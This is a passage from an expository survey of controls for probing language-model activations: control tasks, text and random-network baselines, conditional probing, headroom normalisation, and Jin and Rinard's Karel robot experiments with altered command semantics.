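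The two sides also interpret the same errors differently. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the probe with a hidden layer often tagged singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in the name of a company, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe combined two clues, the ending and the word being a name, into a distinction that ELMo does not encode. Pimentel and colleagues reply that this probe made fewer errors overall, so it is less likely to misrepresent what ELMo encodes. Neither paper tests its explanation, for instance by checking whether ELMo treats these names as plural.

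Pimentel and colleagues propose control functions as an alternative to control tasks. Control functions keep the real labels and remove information from the activations. For example, one replaces each contextual vector with a fixed vector for the word, so that the drop in information measures the contribution of context. Zhu and Rudzicz show that the two controls have almost the same error terms if both use cross-entropy and ideal randomisation. They also claim strong agreement in practice across more than 10,000 probe settings, but this claim is much less well supported than the theoretical result, because the rank correlations between the two criteria were only 0.09 to 0.16. They count these correlations as high because accuracy and cross-entropy correlated about as weakly under a single control.

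Choosing probes only for simplicity or only for accuracy leads to odd conclusions. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues found that, with very simple probes, the best representation for part of speech was a one-hot vector, which only identifies the word. If accuracy is the only goal, probing becomes ordinary research on building the best tagger. The researchers recommend plotting accuracy against complexity for many probes and keeping those that no other probe beats on both.

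Even this did not make BERT look better than simple word vectors for part of speech in Basque, Finnish or Turkish. BERT's advantage became clear when the probe had to parse whole sentences, finding the grammatical head of every word. On a score that combines accuracy and simplicity, BERT reached 0.57 in English and fixed fastText vectors reached 0.40. When a variable can mostly be predicted from single words, a trained model can show little advantage over word vectors, so changing the variable can help more than changing the probe.

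A probe's complexity can be measured in bits as well as in layers. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) keep a model's trained weights and learn which of them to switch off. They count one bit for each switch, whereas an ordinary weight needs several. According to Belinkov, this gave a better trade-off between accuracy and complexity than a nonlinear probe. But switching off weights changes the model's computation, so the result concerns what parts of the network can do rather than what its normal activations contain.

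### A prompt that memorised

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tried to avoid using a separate classifier. They gave GPT-2 a sentence followed by the word to be labelled, and had it output a symbol for that word's part of speech. They kept GPT-2's own weights fixed and trained only a prefix, equivalent to 200 extra tokens at the start of the input, to steer the model towards the task.

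| Method | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Random tags, untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 7.66 |
| Classifier with hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 45.71 |
| Linear classifier | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 35.76 |

The prefix was the least selective of the three methods, as measured by the control task. This surprised Li, Cotterell and Sachan, because the prefix had barely beaten always giving the most common tag when GPT-2 had random weights, which suggested that it could learn little by itself. When they also ran the control task on the random network, accuracy fell for all three methods. The prefix dropped to 7.66 per cent, close to the 6.58 per cent from always giving the most common tag.

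They conclude that the control task wrongly assumes only the probe can learn random tags. The probe's accuracy on these tags depends heavily on which network supplies the activations, so control accuracy does not measure the probe alone.

They are right about this, but the 74.48 per cent still matters. To memorise a tag for each word, a method has to recognise the word and then store its tag. A trained GPT-2 makes the word easier to recognise, and the prefix can evidently store the tag. Together they can therefore memorise most of the random tags, and the real score of 94.28 came from the same combination. The paper acknowledges that noise in a random network may prevent a prefix from learning at all, so the low score on the random network is weaker evidence that the prefix has little capacity. Selectivity is best understood as a property of a probe and a set of activations together.

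### Controls for variables that are not properties of words

Belinkov notes that random labels suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, used Hewitt and Liang's method to build a control task for parts of speech in six languages. They found no obvious equivalent for the topics of news articles or for names that span several words, so they compared the models with random networks instead.

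A control that gives every example its own random label cannot detect memorisation if the probe is scored on held-out examples. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) used this control on models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. They trained linear probes to predict the answer letter, A to D, for 191 questions, then gave each question a random letter and repeated the cross-validation. A test question's random letter has no connection with any letter in the training set, so no probe, however large, can beat 25 per cent on average.

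Selectivity is then little more than accuracy minus chance, and it can still mislead. The correct answer was A for 71 of the 191 questions, so a classifier that always answered A, without using the activations, would score 37 per cent on the real labels and about 25 per cent on the random ones. Its selectivity would be about 12 points.

Random labels for individual examples can still measure capacity if the researcher scores the probe on its training data, as Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues do. A control that works on test data needs a feature that recurs in both the training and test examples, as word types do. The researcher can use this feature as a key, giving each of its values a random label. A good key partly predicts the real variable, and the probe could plausibly read it from the activations.

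For the cups test with six swaps, where none of the 729 equally common sequences appears in both the training and the test data, there are several possible keys:

| Key | Does it recur in the test data? | What high control accuracy would show |
|---|---|---|
| The individual text | No | Cannot occur, except by luck |
| The whole sequence of swaps | No, because of the split | Cannot occur, except by luck |
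| How often each swap occurs | Almost always | The probe can read the counts and memorise an answer for each |

The counts of each kind of swap are a better basis for the control's random labels than whole sequences, which would add nothing because the split already prevents the probe from memorising them. Six swaps of three kinds can have 28 different combinations of counts, such as three of A with B, two of B with C and one of A with C. The researcher assigns a random place to each combination, gives every text the place for its counts, and trains the same probe with the same settings and split.

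With only 28 keys, a single random assignment may resemble the true answers or use one place too often. One combination, two swaps of each kind, covers 90 of the 729 sequences. It is therefore better to repeat the control with perhaps 20 different assignments and report the average and the spread.

The researcher should also work out how much the key could help on the real task. A table that gives the ball's most likely place for each combination of counts is right for 300 of the 729 sequences, or 41 per cent, compared with 33 per cent by chance. If the probe locates the ball correctly in 90 per cent of the test texts, memorised counts cannot explain its accuracy, even if it also learns the random labels perfectly. If it scores 43 per cent and does well on the control, memorised counts are a likely explanation.

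The right key depends on the variable. It could be a step's position for a probe on a chain of reasoning, or the last move together with the square in question for a probe on a board game.

### A probe can compute a rule

A control task gives each key a random label, so it can only detect memorisation. A probe that memorises poorly can still be able to compute the variable from its input. Suppose that after six swaps a model's activations record each swap but not the ball's position. A probe with hidden layers might learn to apply the swaps in order. It would do well on new sequences and, if it were small, badly on random labels. Its selectivity would therefore be high, even though the probe rather than the model had computed the ball's position.

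A linear probe could not work out the ball's final place from separate records of the swaps. It adds up one contribution from each swap, but when all sequences are equally common, no single swap makes one final place more likely than another. The probe can therefore do no better than guessing. This is a more specific reason to use linear probes than their general simplicity, but whether it holds depends on the variable.

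Random labels can't show whether a probe is computing the running total itself in the arithmetic networks of Hupkes and colleagues, for example. If a network stored each number separately with the correct sign, a linear probe could add them up, and random labels would not reveal this, however selective the probe was. A control for this case has to give the probe a different rule to learn from the same text, or test whether it can learn the original rule from an untrained network.

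## Comparing with the input text and with an untrained network

A probe that locates the ball in 90 per cent of texts has beaten guessing, but a classifier that never saw the model's activations might beat guessing too. Researchers therefore fit other predictors to the same examples, with the same splits, and see how much of the probe's lead survives. The usual baselines, roughly from weakest to strongest, are:

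| Baseline | What the predictor gets | Explanation that a clear win removes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | The label frequencies | One value is very common |
| Shuffled labels | The activations, with labels in random order | The procedure turns noise into high scores |
| Word counts or character sequences | The surface of the text | Telltale wording |
| Token embeddings | The model's vector for each token, before any layer | Word meanings without context |
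| Strongest cheap features | Quantities computed from the text for this variable | The shortcuts that the researcher thought of |
| Random weights | Activations of the same architecture, untrained | The architecture alone makes the variable readable |

Shuffled labels are easy to overrate. Researchers keep the activations, shuffle the labels at random and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. A score above chance then points to a fault, such as reporting the best of many layers. The control misses duplicate texts unless all copies get the same shuffled label. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used random labels to check probes that predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer to multiple-choice questions from its activations while it reasons. A probe that combines many tokens was 88.0 per cent accurate on real labels and 28.2 per cent accurate on random ones. The paper takes this as a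 check that the probe is not learning the task on its own, but random labels can't reveal whether a probe computes the answers by a rule.

A probe that predicts the real labels better than shuffled ones shows only that the activations are related to the variable in some way, which is expected of any variable that can be computed from the input.

### What the wording gives away

Harmful and harmless requests often use different words, so a probe for harmful requests may only be detecting keywords. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which alarming words occur in both safe and unsafe requests. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, but "How can I kill a person?" is not. Tsatsos compared the probes with text-only classifiers, which used single words, word pairs, sequences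 of three to five characters, or just the prompt's length. Probes on four base models beat the best of these classifiers by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC on types of prompt that neither had seen in training.

The margin was less reliable on 2,474 prompts from other sources, where it ranged from 0.03 to 0.20 depending on the model. The probes also flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the prompts from one benchmark that sound harmful but are benign. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly respond to how harmful a prompt sounds. A probe's advantage over a text baseline on one dataset therefore doesn't carry over to another.

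A study can test several kinds of surface features with little effort. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probed language models for information about a text's authorship, used character sequences, word sequences and 14 statistics such as text length and punctuation. It also fitted a probe to the average of the text's input embeddings, which, unlike the surface features, are learned in training. Beating this last baseline shows that the layers added something, though a probe that loses to it may still be reading something learned.

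To find the strongest easily computed features, a researcher has to think about the variable. In the cups test with six swaps, a classifier that sees only the last five can be right no more than a third of the time, because the unseen first swap leaves the ball equally likely to be in each place and the later swaps only rearrange those places. A classifier given only the count of each kind of swap reaches 41 per cent. Counts of adjacent pairs are more informative because they keep some of the order. With only three swaps, they always determine where the ball ends up. Two different orders can have the same pairs, as with AB, BC, AB and BC, AB, BC, but both take the ball to the same place.

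A classifier would still have to learn which pairs lead where and apply this to unseen sequences. The full text always determines the ball's place, so a text baseline's score measures only what one classifier learned from one set of features and a limited number of examples.

### Ways to build an untrained network

An untrained network has the trained model's architecture and input, and its layers mix information from different words, so a probe can read more of the context from it than from word counts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared three ways to build such a network, using the Pythia language models. The first used Pythia's weights from before training, which its developers published. The second replaced every trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance.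 The third did the same but kept the trained embeddings.

Heap and colleagues' evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many rarely active features, rather than from probes. On standard measures of autoencoder quality, the re-randomised networks resembled the trained model more closely than the original untrained network did. Heap and colleagues suspect that this is because weights grow or shrink during training and re-randomising preserves their trained scale. A researcher who only uses the weights from before training may therefore be using a weaker control. Whether to keep the trained embeddings depends on the claim, because keeping them isolates what the layers learned, while replacing them tests what training as a whole contributed.

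The features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, while the features from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. This suggests that a network with random weights is a harder baseline to beat for variables that depend on individual words than for variables built up over a passage.

The comparison with an untrained network is especially important for claims about when a model learned something. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that early in training, Pythia's final-layer hidden states encode whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural before the model's outputs reflect it. Given "The keys to the cabinet", an early version of Pythia-1B gave "is" a higher probability than "are", but applying the final version's output weights to the same hidden state reversed the order. A probe that decodes number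 from such a state could be reading something present before training, so the researchers fitted the same probe to the network at step 0. They also fitted one to the prompt's tokens alone, to test for surface cues, and one to random noise, to test whether the classifier could fit inputs unrelated to the task.

### A significance test against random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which didn't correct for the number of places tested, found places in its brain that significantly predicted the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a BERT with random weights. Some of its activation patterns correlated with whether 300 sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, and a probe classified the sentences better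 than chance.

A correction for multiple comparisons removes the spurious correlations. It can't deal with effects that are real but owe nothing to training, such as a probe that picks up the word "awful" as it passes through random layers. For these the paper proposes a test. Researchers fit the same kind of probe to the trained network and to B networks with random weights, and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

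The added ones count the trained network itself. If training had made no difference, the trained network would be one more draw from the same distribution, equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 scores. If four of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 5/101, or just under 0.05. If none do, p is 1/101, or about 0.0099, the smallest value possible with B = 100. The test is valid for any B, and 20 random networks are enough to get below 0.05 if none match the trained one.

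Testing many layers takes more random networks. A researcher who tests all twelve layers of BERT and divides the 0.05 threshold by twelve needs a p-value of at most 0.0042, which is impossible with fewer than 239 random networks. Comparing the best layer's score from each network, trained or random, needs fewer random networks. It also cancels the advantage of picking the best layer, because the random networks get it too.

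*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three variables, with 100 random networks each time:

- For film-review sentiment, linear probes on BERT's activations, averaged over each sentence, beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer. No layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, though the later ones showed an upward trend.
- For part of speech, only BERT's middle layers stayed significantly above the random networks, and their lead was much smaller than their lead over always giving the most common tag.
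- For the latitude and longitude of named places, the model was Pythia-160m and the random networks kept its trained embeddings. The raw embeddings gave an R² (the share of variance that the probe explains) of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layers their lead was about 25 standard deviations.

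The last figure shows how strongly the result depends on whether a study reports the gain over random networks in R² or in standard deviations. Random networks differ very little from one another, so a modest gain in R² can equal a very large number of standard deviations. The test shows that training contributed something, and the difference in R² measures how much.

### Losing to a random network

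A trained network that fails this test may still encode the variable. Much of the information about part of speech is linearly available in the token embeddings and survives random layers, so a probe can recover it from both networks, and the test measures only the difference between them. The sentiment result also comes from one experiment with 1,000 sentences and a single way of averaging activations, which isn't enough to establish that the networks don't differ.

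Training can also add information that depends on context while making the word's identity harder for a probe to recover. If the gain and the loss are about equal, the trained and random networks get similar scores for different reasons, and the difference between their scores hides what training added.

Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* gives an example with a sentence that contains "record" both as a noun and as a verb. A probe given only the words tags 75 per cent of the sentence correctly, missing one of the two. A representation could encode the part of speech only where a word departs from its usual one, and be zero everywhere else. A probe on this representation would score 25 per cent, 50 points below the words-only baseline. But the representation supplies the information the baseline lacks, so a probe given both the words and the representation would tag every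 word correctly.

### Supplying the baseline to the probe

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, turn this into a method. Let O be the baseline features and A the activations. They train one probe on the two joined together and another on the baseline joined to a string of zeros, and report

Perf([O; A]) − Perf([O; 0]),

where Perf is any measure of performance on held-out data. In the example this is 100 − 75, a gain of 25 points. Because the first probe already has O, the activations lose nothing by leaving out what O contains.

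If performance is the negative of cross-entropy, the difference estimates conditional usable information,

I_V(A → Z | O) = H_V(Z | O) − H_V(Z | O, A).

Here V is the family of probes, and H_V is the lowest cross-entropy that any probe in V can reach from the given inputs. V must include probes that ignore part of their input, so in theory adding activations can never make the best probe worse. With limited data, the trained joint probe can still do worse because it has more weights to fit.

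Conditional probing helps with the disputed ranking of ELMo's two layers. Hewitt and Liang had suspected that the first layer did better on part of speech partly because words are easier to identify there. Hewitt and colleagues used ELMo's word embeddings as the baseline O. When they subtracted the baseline's score, the first layer provided 0.20 bits and the second 0.16. When they gave the probe the embeddings as well, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer was still ahead, but by half as much, which is consistent with Hewitt and Liang's suspicion. In RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, part-of-speech information had seemed to fade in the deeper layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available in the embeddings fades, while the information that depends on context persists much deeper. For names and sentiment, the correction did not change the trend across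 layers.

Instead of taking O from the embeddings, a researcher could use the order-blind counts in the cups test, or the activations of an untrained network, and measure what the trained activations add. Using the untrained network would answer the same question as the test against random networks, without penalising the trained model for information it has dropped.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

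A gain over the baseline is still hard to interpret without knowing how large it could have been. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing every probe score between two reference points. For a numerical variable Z, input X and restricted information O, which is some part or summary of the input, they are

floor = 1 − E[Var(Z | O)] / Var(Z)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(Z | X)] / Var(Z).

Var(Z | O) is the variance that remains in Z for someone who has seen O, and E averages it over examples. The floor is therefore the best R² possible from the restricted information, and the ceiling the best possible from the whole input. No probe on activations computed from that input can exceed the ceiling, for the same reason that computation cannot add information. The difference between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

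U = (R² of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For categorical variables, Garg uses accuracy instead of R². In the cups test with six swaps, the floor is 41 per cent, the accuracy of predictions from the swap counts. The ceiling is 100 per cent because the text determines the answer. A probe with 90 per cent accuracy recovers 83 per cent of the headroom between floor and ceiling, and one with 43 per cent accuracy recovers 3 per cent.

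Headroom can disappear in two ways. If cups with the ball under them hardly ever moved, the starting place would predict nearly everything and the floor would rise towards the ceiling. If the text left out some of the swaps, even a perfect reader would be unsure where the ball was, and the ceiling would fall towards the floor. Garg proves a bound for each case. Suppose Z depends on O and on a hidden quantity *h*. Then

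headroom ≤ E[L² Var(*h* | O)] / Var(Z)

headroom ≤ M² I(X; *h* | O) / (2 Var(Z)),

where L is the fastest rate at which Z changes with *h* for a given O, M is the most that *h* can change Z, and I(X; *h* | O) is the information about *h* that the rest of the input adds to O, measured with natural logarithms. The first bound shrinks when Z barely depends on *h*, and the second when the input barely reveals it.

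### A falling score without a worse representation

The method's clearest result comes from small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. The network receives each study's reported effect and its sampling variance σᵢ². The right weight for a study is 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), but the network does not receive τ², the variance of the true effects across studies. Garg probed for the logarithm of the sum of these weights, with the sampling variances as O. A probe can therefore score above the floor only if something about τ² has been inferred from the reported effects.

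When the data shifted so that sampling noise dominated, the largest network's probe score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information about τ², not because the representation was damaged. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, but the probe still recovered a similar share of the headroom between them, 82 per cent compared with 78 per cent before. Conditional probing alone would have been misleading here, because its gain roughly halved, from 0.58 to 0.31, but so did the headroom for the same linear probes.

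On the original data, the network's error was within 3 per cent of that of an ideal estimator that is given τ². After the shift, it was about twice the ideal estimator's error. Some of this gap may be unavoidable, since the network has to infer τ². Even so, the share of headroom can stay stable while the network's answers get worse relative to the ideal.

Raw scores can also exaggerate differences between datasets. In scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, Garg probed for a quantity that depends on how much a gene's activity varies from cell to cell. The probe scored 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another, but sequencing depth alone gave floors of 0.60 and 0.13. The probe therefore recovered a similar share of the headroom above those floors, 57 and 52 per cent.

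### Published probes against the text alone

In 2024 Gurnee and Tegmark reported that the Llama-2 language models encode the coordinates of places and the dates of people and works. Garg computed floors for their probes from the spelling of the names, using sequences of two to four characters:

| Names | Spelling floor | Probe, 7B / 70B model | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 70% / 77% |
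| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 63% / 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −17% / 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 46% / 58% |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 75% / 86% |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 21% / 54% |

Spelling explains a surprising amount, but the probes for world and US places do much better than spelling alone. The probes for New York City do not, perhaps because the names contain boroughs and numbers that reveal the location. The spelling baseline for world places is also higher than the 0.45 from Pythia-160m's embeddings on the same collection of names. The two studies used different classifiers, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that an untrained network may not always be the hardest baseline to beat.

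Marks and Tegmark's 2023 probes for whether a statement is true show why it is useful to test on different wording. A text classifier alone was 99 per cent accurate on statements that one number is larger than another. When both methods were trained on these number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the text classifier's accuracy fell to 49 per cent, while the probes scored 97 per cent.

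Comparison with the input text most weakened the evidence from probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation. The probes were 94 to 98 per cent accurate, but a classifier using only the wording was 92 to 98 per cent accurate. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with these attributes, so the text was full of cues. Garg rightly draws no conclusion about whether the model represents its user, because the text classifier left almost no room for a probe to do better.

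The normalised scores for language models are approximate. Nobody can compute how well an ideal reader would place a city from its name, so Garg sets the ceiling to 1, which makes positive scores too low. A better text classifier would raise the floor and lower most of the shares in the table. The choice of O also changes the question, so researchers should choose it before they have the probe results, ideally as a series of increasingly rich baselines.

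### Whether any baseline can settle the matter

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, doubt that baselines can show that a model encodes linguistic structure. They trained probes to predict a word's neighbours from that word's activations in BERT. With a vocabulary of 8,282 words, the probes predicted the next word correctly 62 per cent of the time and the previous word 51 per cent of the time, using the best layer for each. For words three places away, accuracy was still 15 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent from the embedding layer.

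A single word's activations carry information about much of the surrounding text, so a probe that sees only those activations may work out the grammar from that text. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis. Random labels don't address it because they test only memorisation, and word embeddings don't because they contain no information about neighbouring words. An untrained network's activations do contain that information, but a trained network may store it in a form that is easier for the probe to use, without representing any grammar. Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that we probably can't find a baseline that differs from the model only in lacking the variable until someone fully understands the model.

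Limiting the probe's training data did not help either. With up to 512 training examples on one grammatical task and 1,024 on another, BERT's embedding layer beat its sixth layer, which did better only with more data. The results also depended on vector size. Doubling the length of ELMo's word embeddings by repeating them, which adds no information, made them outperform the first recurrent layer on training sets of up to 2,048 examples.

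Conditional probing can answer part of the objection. A researcher supplies the neighbouring words as O and tests whether the activations add anything. If they do, what that type of probe can extract from the identity of those words does not explain the score. It also helps to choose a variable that a linear probe cannot work out from a record of the context. The ball's place is one, because a linear probe cannot combine separate records of the swaps. Random layers might combine the swaps in useful ways, and the comparison with random networks measures how much they do.

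These comparisons don't answer the rest of the objection, which is that training may have given the network a cleaner record of the text, or useful partial results, from which the probe computes the variable itself. A probe on such a network would do better than a probe on the untrained network and every text baseline in the table. The same should be true for other variables computed from the same text, including ones that would never have helped the network in training.

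## Keeping the text and changing the rules behind it

If a network stores only a clean record of the text, a probe that computes the ball's position from that record should do equally well under different rules. Suppose a researcher decides that "swap A and B" now means what "swap B and C" used to mean, and vice versa. The texts and activations stay the same, but the code that tracks the ball now produces different labels, and the researcher trains a new probe on them. The new probe uses the same record and has to learn a rule of the same form. If it does clearly worse than the old probe, the activations must make the ball's position easier to compute under the original rules, which we would not expect in an untrained network.

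*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) developed this control for a model that writes programs for a simulated robot.

### A model trained on robot programs

The robot comes from Karel, a teaching language developed at Stanford. It stands on an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles and markers, and has five commands: move one space forward, turn right, turn left, put down a marker and pick one up. Moving into an obstacle has no effect. The programs have no loops or conditions, so each command produces exactly one new state.

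Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands and ran each on five random grids. Each training text contained the five input grids, the five output grids and then the program, but none of the intermediate grids between input and output. They trained a transformer with 350 million weights from scratch to predict the next token in these texts. When they gave it new pairs of input and output grids, it wrote a program that turned all five inputs into the right outputs in 92.4 per cent of cases.

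The latent variable is the robot's state partway through a program. Jin and Rinard probed for three features of it: the direction the robot faces, its position relative to where it started, and whether an obstacle is directly ahead. They let the model write a program, averaged its activations over all layers just before each command, and trained three probes on the resulting vectors: a linear one, one with one hidden layer, and one with two. A probe's score is the geometric mean of its accuracies on the three features. The probes' target, called the "current" state, is the state after the command the model is about to write, so a probe also has to predict that command.

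For the first half of training, the model wrote repetitive programs and got about 10 per cent right. The programs then became more varied, but only 25 per cent were correct three quarters of the way through training. Nearly all the improvement came in the last quarter. Over the second half, a linear fit between the probe's score and the share of correct programs had an R² of 0.904 for the linear probe, 0.886 for the probe with one hidden layer and 0.821 for the probe with two. These fits use about ten snapshots of a single model. Many quantities that improve late in training would fit about as well, so the correlation is weak evidence that the encoding explains the programs.

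The probes' raw scores were also sometimes high when the model had learned almost nothing about the robot. About a fifth of the way through training, the model answered every task with nine commands to pick up a marker. The probes scored well because they had only one program to learn.

### The syntactic record hypothesis

The probes were trained on the true states, and two of them had hidden layers, so they might have learned to run the programs themselves. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis, under which the activations contain only the input grids and a list of the commands so far, and the probe computes the resulting states.

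Random labels can't test this account. If each program state had random features, no rule would connect one state with the next, so a probe would do badly whether it ran the commands perfectly or read a state the model had already computed.

The control therefore has to give the probe another rule that it could compute. Jin and Rinard set two requirements. The new rules may only reassign existing operations to commands, so they can't introduce a diagonal jump, for instance. They must also leave the way commands combine into programs unchanged. Jin and Rinard tried two sets of alternative rules:

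| Command | Flipped rules | Adversarial rules |
|---|---|---|
| Turn right | Turn left | Move |
| Turn left | Turn right | Turn right |
| Move | Move | Turn left |
| Pick up a marker | Pick up a marker | Turn right |
| Put down a marker | Put down a marker | Turn left |

They reran every program from the same starting grids under each set of rules, recorded the new states, and trained new probes to predict these from the original activations. For example, take a robot that starts at (0, 0) facing north, with no obstacles nearby, and a program of four commands. The first coordinate counts spaces east and the second counts spaces north:

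| Command | Original state | Flipped state | Adversarial state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right | (0, 0), east | (0, 0), west | (0, 1), north |
| Move | (1, 0), east | (−1, 0), west | (0, 1), west |
| Turn left | (1, 0), north | (−1, 0), north | (0, 1), north |
| Move | (1, 1), north | (−1, 1), north | (0, 1), west |

A probe given a list of the commands and the starting state could learn any of these three columns. If the activations held the original states but not the list, the probe would first have to convert those states.

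### What remained after the control

These are the scores for the current state at the end of training, in per cent:

| Probe | Original | Flipped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

All three probes did best on the original rules. Jin and Rinard conclude that the activations contain more than a record of syntax. The control also removed the misleading scores from early in training, when the model kept writing the same few programs. Probes then did about equally well on the original and flipped states, so the gap was close to zero.

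However, the raw score of the probe with one hidden layer fell by only about two points under the flipped rules. The activations could therefore contain a record of the commands as well as some encoding of the states, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the 79.1 per cent comes from each.

We would also expect a small gap from a model that tracks the robot perfectly, because the flipped path is a mirror image of the original. Flipping the rules exchanges east and west if the robot started facing north or south, and north and south if it started facing east or west. A probe that has access to the original direction and the starting direction can therefore compute the flipped direction without using any commands. Jin and Rinard make the same point about paths that meet no obstacles, so they expected the adversarial rules to produce a larger gap.

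The adversarial rules have a different weakness. The new states may be inherently harder to predict. Two of the five commands turn the robot under the original rules, while four do under the adversarial ones. Someone who knows only the starting direction can correctly guess the direction after one random command 60 per cent of the time under the original rules and 40 per cent under the adversarial ones. After two commands, the figures are 44 and 36 per cent. An imperfect probe that reads only a record could therefore score lower on the adversarial states.

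The way the gap changed during training is evidence against this as a full explanation. Halfway through, when the model's programs were varied but mostly wrong, the probes did about equally well on the original and adversarial states. The gap opened as the programs improved. If the adversarial states were simply harder, there should have been a gap at the halfway point too, although the probes' scores were at their lowest then and had less room to differ. For probes with two hidden layers, the final gap was 6.2 points, compared with 12.4 for one hidden layer, and its growth over training did not follow program accuracy to a statistically significant degree.

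### The output grids in the prompt

A mere record could also favour the original rules because the model's prompt includes the output grids, and most of its programs reach them under those rules. A record that includes these grids therefore gives a probe clues about where the robot is heading. The clues are much less useful to a probe for flipped states, because the program usually ends somewhere else under the flipped rules.

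Jin and Rinard ran an experiment that removes these clues, although they designed it to test whether the model can interpret programs without outputs. They replaced every output grid with an empty one and made the model read the random program from the dataset instead of writing its own. The model can't foresee a random command, so the fairest comparison is for the state after the last command it has read. These are the scores for that state and, in the last two columns, the original score minus the flipped one:

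| Probe | Original, outputs shown | Original, outputs hidden | Gap, outputs shown | Gap, outputs hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 64.4 | 60.5 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| One hidden layer | 83.6 | 79.8 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Two hidden layers | 85.6 | 82.5 | 1.7 | 0.1 |

Hiding the outputs lowered the scores by only three or four points but almost eliminated the gap. Much of the original gap may have come from the output grids, or from the model's plans for reaching them. But the experiment also switched to random programs, and its results don't show how much each change shrank the gap. Jin and Rinard emphasise that the linear probe's small gap still grew with the model's accuracy, and that mirror-image states make the flipped rules a demanding baseline.

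The gap between original and adversarial scores remained, at 9.1, 15.1 and 4.8 points. Once the outputs are hidden, the evidence against a pure record therefore comes mainly from the adversarial rules, whose states are harder to guess.

### Recall from the training data

A model might also recall some of the intermediate states instead of computing them. If a training text showed the result of a six-command program, the model could reuse that result in a longer program that begins with the same six commands. Jin and Rinard limited this by excluding programs of fewer than six commands from training, so no training text showed a grid after fewer than six commands. The test programs had between one and ten commands.

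The probe with one hidden layer still predicted the robot's position with 92.9 per cent accuracy after one command and 74.9 per cent after five. Accuracy fell steadily with each command, as it would if small errors built up during execution. For direction, accuracy rose from 79.7 per cent after five commands to 82.1 after six, the shortest length in training, then fell again. Jin and Rinard take this rise as a sign of some recall. The gap between original and flipped scores grew over the first five commands, where the model had no results to recall, so recall alone does not explain it.

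### Drawing the data as a causal graph

*On the Acquisition of Formal Semantics in Statistical Models of Language* (Jin, 2024), a doctoral thesis, combines the robot experiment with a more formal method, which Jin and Rinard set out in *Latent Causal Probing* (2024). They criticise existing controls for probes because most lack a formal guarantee, which makes it hard to apply them correctly or interpret the results. They also warn that an unsuitable baseline measures the difference between two sets of rules as well as what the model has learned. Both criticisms apply to the adversarial rules.

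The method starts from a structural causal model, a graph with a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable may directly affect another. For example, rain may lead people to take an umbrella to work, partly because they see the rain and partly because the forecast mentions it. To find out how much the forecast contributes, one could compare umbrella use on rainy days with and without someone forcing the weather station to forecast sun. The difference is called the necessary indirect effect.

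In the graph for the robot texts, the initial grid and the commands have no causes. Each later grid depends on the previous grid and one command. The text shows the first and last grids and all the commands, so the grids in between are the latent variables. Working out these grids would help a model predict the last command. If the robot is one space short of its final position and facing it, the next command is probably "move".

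The training data don't always determine the latent values. Jin and Rinard give an example with the commands "put down a marker" and "turn right". Under the usual rules, the robot puts a marker where it stands and then turns. Under another set of rules, the first command makes it jump to a random place, and the second brings it back, puts down a marker and turns it. Both sets of rules produce the same final grid but different grids after the first command. If this were the only training text, nobody could tell from the data which rules had produced it.

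A latent value is bound if all the rules consistent with the training data give it the same value, and free if they don't. Training a probe on bound values and testing it on free ones shows whether the activations encode the values given by the true rules even where the data doesn't determine them. Testing on bound values instead shows only how well the probe can extract what the data already determines.

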